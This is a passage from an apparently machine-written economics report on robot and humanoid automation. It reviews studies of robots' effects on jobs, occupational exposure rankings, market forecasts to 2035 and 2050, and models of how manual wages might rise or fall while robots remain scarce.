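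Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. This amounts to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot nationally. The loss within the commuting zone where the robot was installed was about six jobs, partly because people without wages spend less in local shops. The national loss is smaller because cheaper goods help people elsewhere, but that estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between areas.

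Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner applied a similar method to Germany from 1994 to 2014, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, and the researchers could follow individuals through social-security records. An earlier version of the study estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or 275,000 over the two decades. New service jobs in the same areas offset the whole loss.

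German factory workers exposed to robots were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role, but factories hired fewer young people. German unions and works councils may have encouraged this, and some of the robots' benefits went to Germany's own machine builders, whereas American towns that lost car plant jobs had neither advantage.

Later studies have not settled the question. Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito studied prices for different kinds of robot in Japan between 1978 and 2017 and found that lower prices increased both the number of robots and employment. In France, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that manufacturers that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors shrank and employment in the industry as a whole fell. This explains why studies of individual companies often make robots look better for workers than studies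 of whole industries do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, cites opposing conclusions about industrial robots as a reason for humility in forecasting.

The American figure gives 56 million lost jobs when applied to the low path's 17 million humanoids in 2035, and the German figure gives none. Neither estimate transfers well to humanoids. An industrial arm does one job at high speed in a factory built around it, while a humanoid on the low path does the work of one person. The German workers also had service jobs to move into. If robots could do most manual work, they could also do many of the new jobs in kitchens, warehouses and hospitals.

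### Which occupations are exposed

Robots will affect some jobs much sooner than others. In October 2026 Sartor and colleagues published a measure that ranks 774 American occupations by how closely their work matches what robots are meant to do. They drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, from 78 documents. A language model then scored how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. An occupation's raw score is

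$$E = \frac{\sum_a R_a \, w_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

where $R_a$ is the total score of ability *a* across the 16 capabilities, and $w_a$ reflects how important the ability is in that occupation and how much of it the job requires. Spatial orientation scores 11.75 out of a possible 16, manual dexterity 7 and written expression 0.31.

Pile-driver operators are the most exposed to robots, followed by sewing-machine operators. Truck drivers and logging workers also rank near the top, and university teachers of foreign languages are the least exposed. Exposed occupations tend to pay less and require less education. The ranking is almost the reverse of one for exposure to language models. Construction is the occupational group most exposed to robots and least exposed to language models, and computing jobs are the opposite. Only 18 percent of workers are in industries with high exposure to robots, compared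 with 43 percent for AI.

Airline pilots rank 14th because flying takes spatial orientation, depth perception and precise control, which closely match robot capabilities. But regulators and passengers would have to accept an empty cockpit, and the scores don't account for regulation, cost or safety. They also don't depend on whether any existing robot can do the work, and they don't distinguish robots that replace workers from robots that help them. Sartor and colleagues recommend reading the scores as a ranking and an upper bound. A second language model produced nearly the same order of occupations, which suggests that the result isn't specific to one model, though both models could share the same mistakes.

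Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34 percent of all American working hours. But about half of physical tasks are feasible only in places built for the machine, such as an assembly line, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026). Taxi drivers are the most exposed, while nurses and repair workers are among the least exposed because their work requires fine handling that robots can't yet do.

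Nearly all of this is too expensive for now, because robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. A robot that packs goods by hand costs $45,400 a year, against $49,000 for a worker, but automating the work of welders, cleaners or dishwashers costs about four to six times as much as employing them. A robot can weld, but a welder's job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality. If robots became 20 percent cheaper, the share would rise only to 0.8 percent of working hours, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*.

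Anthropic calculates that if prices kept falling at their historical rate of about 3 percent a year, the share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Goldman expects humanoid prices to fall faster, from an average of $41,788 in 2025 to $21,349 in 2035, or 6.5 percent a year. If the full cost of using robots fell at that rate, the share would reach 10 percent in about 18 years. Installation and maintenance probably won't get cheaper that quickly, but better AI could let one robot do more of a job.

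Anthropic also looked back over 50 years and found that wages and employment fell more, relative to other jobs, in the occupations most exposed to robots. This is weaker evidence than the studies of local areas, because many of the same jobs also moved to other countries. Each year over the period, robots became able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, halving the remaining work would take 34 years, so the high path requires robots to improve much faster than they have in the past.

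### Forecasts to 2035 and 2050

Banks and consultancies disagree widely about how many humanoids the world will buy in 2035. Interact Analysis forecasts sales of $15 billion, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*. Barclays forecasts $40 billion to $200 billion, as Quinn reports in *"Physical AI" Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035*. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) has a baseline of $300 billion and an optimistic scenario of $750 billion. Dividing each figure by Goldman's average price for 2035 gives a rough number of robots.

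| Forecaster | Sales in 2035 | Robots at $21,349 each |
|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | $15 billion | 700,000 |
| Barclays | $40–200 billion | 1.9–9.4 million |
| Goldman Sachs | $138 billion | 6.5 million |
| Roland Berger | $300–750 billion | 14–35 million |

Even the highest figure is well below the high path's 60 million, because none of these forecasts assumes a sudden leap in abilities.

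The forecasts also change quickly. In January 2024 Goldman Sachs (2024) quadrupled its estimate for 2035 to 1.4 million humanoids. In August 2026 it raised that estimate more than fourfold, citing better AI models, more investment and government support. Under the new forecast, makers reach about 1.4 million a year in 2031, four years earlier than under the previous one. That revision moved the date by more than any memory shortage did in the calculations above.

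Morgan Stanley forecasts about a billion humanoids in use by 2050, 930 million of them in industry and commerce. It expects growth to be slow until the mid-2030s and faster after that. The bank puts the market at $5 trillion, according to Robozaps, a robot vendor, while Roland Berger expects $2 trillion to $4 trillion. If each robot did the work of one person, a billion would do half of today's manual work. To reach a billion by 2050 from the low path's 17 million in 2035, the number in use would have to double about every two and a half years. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley expects shipments in China to reach only 446,000 a year by 2030, about half of Goldman's figure for the world.

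Of these forecasts, only Denain and Rivière's includes an explicit supply limit. The others appear to work from demand. In its 2024 report, for example, Goldman assumed that robots would replace 5 to 15 percent of workers in suitable jobs. Goldman does estimate that each humanoid needs $3,000 to more than $6,000 worth of chips, but it treats this as sales for chipmakers, not as a limit on the number of robots.

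Leaving chips out of the slow forecasts probably does little harm. Keeping a billion robots in use would take 200 million new ones a year if each lasted five years. If memory supply kept growing by 15 percent a year until 2050, 5 percent of it would be enough for 286 million robots a year, even at 200 GB each. The omission is more serious in forecasts where robots multiply faster than chipmakers can build new factories.

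## Wages and work while robots remain scarce

At the end of 2030, robots do only 0.1 percent of the world's manual work on the low path to 2035 and 1.2 percent on the high path. AI could be doing a large share of office work by then, because that work doesn't require robots. For some years, software might replace accountants and programmers while people still did nearly all the building, cooking and repairing. Whether manual workers' pay rose or fell in those years would depend mainly on how productive the AI was and how many former office workers wanted manual jobs.

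### People directed by AI

Forethought calls the first stage of the industrial explosion it describes "AI-directed human labour", which requires no robots. Workers would wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone, and an AI would advise them as they worked. The AI could also use the recordings to reorganise a whole factory, or coordinate hundreds of people on a building site. Forethought estimates that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it and extra manual workers would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

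The estimate for better workers rests on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and on American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. But strength and practice explain part of the gap, and nobody on an assembly line can work faster than the line. Some of the best evidence on AI advice comes from office work. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covers about 5,000 customer-support agents. AI suggestions raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, but hardly helped the most experienced. So AI can spread good workers' methods. The average gain was far short of a doubling, but that AI was much weaker than today's.

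The threefold gain from better-run firms depends on AI being able to raise the average firm to the level of the top ones. Top firms lead partly because they have newer machines, better products and better workers, and the effect of better workers is already included in the first factor. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile plants free management consulting and found that productivity rose 17 percent in the first year (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). An AI manager that stayed at the plant permanently might achieve more, but tripling output would probably require new equipment too.

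Physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working hours, so moving all other working hours to physical tasks would multiply manual hours by about 2.2 (1 ÷ 0.46). Forethought's doubling of manual labor therefore requires nearly all office work to disappear and nearly everyone who did it to take a manual job. If half the office hours moved, manual hours would grow by a factor of 1.6. The new manual workers would need tools, though a factory that runs one shift could add a second on the same machines.

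For a more cautious estimate, suppose that AI advice closes half the gap between average and best workers and a quarter of the gap between average and top firms, and that half the office hours move. Output then grows by

$$1.4 \times 1.5 \times 1.6 \approx 3.4$$

Even that would be an extraordinary boom. It would also help end the robot shortage, because gear factories could use the same methods. Chip factories would gain less because they are already highly automated.

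### Why manual wages could rise or fall

If an AI can design a house for a few cents, more people can afford to build one, so builders become scarce and their pay should rise. But the architects who used to design houses also need work, and some of them will compete for building jobs.

A small example shows how either force can win. Suppose an economy has 50 office workers and 50 manual workers, each producing one unit of work. It needs both kinds, so its output is

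$$Y = \frac{2PI}{P + I}$$

where *P* is the amount of manual work and *I* the amount of office work. A manual worker's wage equals what one more of them would add to output:

$$w = 2\left(\frac{I}{P+I}\right)^2$$

| Case | Office work | Manual work | Manual wage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | |
| AI does four times as much office work, and nobody changes jobs | 200 | 50 | 1.28 | +156% |
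| The same, but all 50 office workers take manual jobs | 200 | 100 | 0.89 | +78% |
| AI does only half as much again, and all 50 take manual jobs | 75 | 100 | 0.37 | −27% |

The wage rises whenever office work grows by a larger factor than manual work. The worst case for manual workers is an AI just good enough to replace office workers but not productive enough to make the economy much richer. Even unlimited office work could raise the wage only to 2, four times its starting level, because manual work would then be the only limit on output.

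The example would count robots as extra manual workers. In the third case, robots that did the work of 100 people would bring the wage back down to 0.50. Manual workers would keep the higher wage until somebody built those robots.

The example assumes that displaced office workers can switch jobs at once. But an accountant might need years to become an electrician, so electricians' pay could jump at first and slip back later. AI guidance would shorten the training, which would help the accountant but hurt electricians whose pay depends on knowledge few others have.

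Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, develop the same idea more fully. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. Workers move freely between the two. As AI takes over more intelligence tasks, wages rise and then fall, because the gains from each further task shrink while more people move into physical work.

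That result assumes a fixed stock of AI computers and software. If the stock doubles every six months, wages rise while intelligence work is being automated and level off some time after that automation is complete. Fast growth in AI therefore helps workers in this model, as long as the economy can't easily replace physical goods and services with virtual ones. Several of the model's parameters are illustrative, so it can't predict when wages would peak. But the share of people employed in intelligence work offers a test, because automation can lower wages in the model only if that share is falling.

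### Models in which computing power or machines are scarce

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, but that each task uses up computing power. For physical work, the model treats computing power and energy as a single bundle, so robots are not a separate input. In the long run, a person whose work AI can do earns

$$W = A \times C$$

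where *C* is the computing power it would take to do that person's work and *A* is what a unit of computing power can earn elsewhere. If replacing a nurse takes 100 units and each could earn $500 a year doing something else, the nurse earns $50,000. People whose work nobody bothers to automate earn less than this limit.

How wages change as AI automates work depends on whether computing power or algorithms are the bottleneck. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least of it. Total wages rise smoothly, though pay in a particular occupation dips while AI is taking over some of its tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only the right algorithms are missing, each breakthrough automates a task at once, and wages can jump up or down. Office work could change abruptly, since companies can run a new model on computers they already have.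 Manual work is more likely to change gradually, because manufacturers must first build the robots.

Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The proof fails if land or minerals also limit production. Where it holds, some workers could still suffer large losses, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero even if wages rise.

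Investment matters more in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where automation pushes wages down and building more machines pushes them up by making the remaining human work more valuable. Of the paper's four scenarios, the one closest to a robot shortage begins with a burst of automation, for example of office jobs, that leaves a long list of harder tasks for people. Wages collapse within the first few years because there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people are no longer scarce. Wages start to grow again from about year 9, when there are enough machines. All workers are interchangeable in this model, so wages collapse more suddenly than they would if, for example, accountants needed time to retrain.

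In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, newly automated tasks need special equipment that nobody has built yet. They have AI computers in mind, but the same reasoning would apply to robots. Suppose a robot costs $15,000 a year to own and run and does the work of a labourer who earns $40,000. While robots are rare, their owners can rent them out for nearly $40,000, so the labourer's pay hardly changes even though robots cost much less. As robots multiply, the rent falls towards $15,000 and the wage falls with it. Once robots do all of that work, building more of them raises the pay of people in other jobs.

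Korinek and Suh also examine a deliberate slowdown. In their scenario of full automation within 20 years, a government that wanted to maximise wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had. A lasting robot shortage would have a similar effect without anyone choosing it. But Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks only in the short term, because people can build more of them, unlike the minerals that go into chips.

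Of the three models, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers computing power in the most detail, but it does not calculate wages. Investment buys chips and research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Computing power costs more when it is expanded quickly, and the tasks AI can't yet do limit how much output grows from automating the others. The model predicts that while automation is under way, the economy will grow at 2 to 20 times the recent rate of 3 percent a year.

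Epoch AI acknowledges that the GATE model lets software replace people in every task, though in practice many tasks would need equipment such as robots. The model does not distinguish between manual and office work, and displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are not its forecasts.

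| Model | Scarce input | Mechanism | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo, computing power scarce | Computing power and energy | AI takes over tasks as computing power grows | Total rises smoothly, with dips in some occupations |
| Restrepo, algorithms scarce | Ways to automate each task | Breakthroughs automate tasks overnight | Sudden jumps up or down |
| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation | Machines of all kinds | Automation outruns investment, which later catches up | Early collapse, growth again from about year 9 |
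| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | Machines, then nothing that only people can supply | Machines become able to do every task | Slight rise, then collapse before year 20 |
| GATE | Computing power | Investment in AI speeds up growth, which pays for more AI | Not calculated |

Of the analyses discussed here, Kording and Marinescu's model best fits a period when robots are scarce, because it treats physical and office work separately. It suggests that manual pay would rise at first if AI were very productive. The gain would shrink as more office workers moved into manual jobs, and robots would push wages down once there were enough of them to compete with people. Other analyses focus on later periods. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explicitly sets aside the case in which robots are technically possible but nobody builds them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages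 below subsistence level* argues that wages could plausibly fall that far within 100 years, although people might live well on other income.

### The robot build-up in AI 2027

The shortage of robots lasts less than two years in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. By October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only 1 percent in a year. In 2028 a fictional company, OpenBrain, converts car factories, and planners expect a million robots a month by mid-year, including humanoids, driverless vehicles and factory equipment. By 2029 most people are obsolete, and only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy, according to notes in Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027*.

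A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids by the end of 2030. Part of the difference arises because the scenario defines robots more broadly. Most of the rest comes from its assumption that superintelligent AI would design the robots and manage the expansion.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. The AI 2027 scenario's main argument is that better researchers can get more out of the same computers, which addresses the first kind of limit. It doesn't show that factories can be built faster, so the scenario's dates for robots need a separate defence.

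Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since revised their software forecasts several times. They most closely track the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moves Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves the group's forecasts slightly earlier again and estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

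Neither update gives a date for robots. If the robot build-up were delayed in proportion, production would reach a million robots a month between late 2028 and late 2029. But that pace is for software progress, and factories could easily fall further behind. If AI learns to program sooner while gear factories take as long as ever to build, the period in which only office workers face replacement gets longer.

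### Other forecasts of robot timing

Journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a much longer gap. In the Asterisk discussion with Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He compared them to Waymo's driverless taxis, which already work, but Waymo will need years to build factories and get regulatory approval before most taxis are driverless. In the scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots become about as reliable and widely adopted between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo was in 2025.

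*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a median forecast of mid-2030, from the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first general AI to pass a set of cognitive and robotics tests. The forecast dates from February 2025, before nearly two years of rapid progress. It also concerns only the first system to pass, which might be a single machine in a laboratory. Adding Lee's 10 to 20 years to that date would put the first 100 million to a billion robots between 2040 and 2050. On the high path, robots pass 100 million in 2035.

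### How far the delay protects manual workers

A shortage of humanoids does little to protect drivers. A driverless lorry needs sensors and a powerful computer but no robotic hands, and the vehicle industry is already large. One percent of the world's yearly car output is 900,000 vehicles, about 18 times the number of humanoids expected to ship in 2026. Farms, mines and warehouses can also buy machines built for one job. Plumbers, care workers and others who do varied tasks in places designed for people have the most time before robots can take over their work.

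Factory workers have some protection because partial automation leaves so much for people to do. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, report that a modern car plant with 1,000 robots still employs 3,000 to 5,000 people. Small failures add up on a long production line. If each of 50 stations works 99 percent of the time, the whole line gets through a cycle without a failure only

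$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per station the figure is 95 percent. The need for people on site could therefore fall quite suddenly once robots became reliable enough. All three researchers are affiliated with a robotics company, LeTau Robotics, and expect larger changes than most economists do.

Scarce robots would go to the employers who save the most by using them, so early displacement would be concentrated in better-paid manual jobs and in rich countries. Fang and colleagues warn that garment workers in countries such as Bangladesh could lose their jobs even if no robots arrived there, because factories might move closer to their customers once robots learned to handle cloth. That seems a long way off, since Bangladesh set its minimum wage for garment workers at about $113 a month in 2023, and Anthropic's estimate for a robot that packs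 goods by hand, $45,400 a year, is more than 30 times that wage.

Automation can also affect workers before the machines arrive, because employers plan ahead. In office work, hiring has already changed more than pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed work, with little effect on wages. Some of these young people may now be looking for manual jobs, though the study doesn't show where they went.

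Employers could cut back on training manual workers years before they can buy robots. Suppose a building firm spends $30,000 to train an apprentice and gets back $10,000 a year afterwards, so it needs three years to recover the money. If the owner expects affordable robots two years after the training ends, the apprenticeship looks like a loss, even if a gear shortage delays the robots until 2040. Experienced builders would earn more in the meantime because there would be fewer of them, but the young person who wanted the apprenticeship would be left without a trade or an office job.
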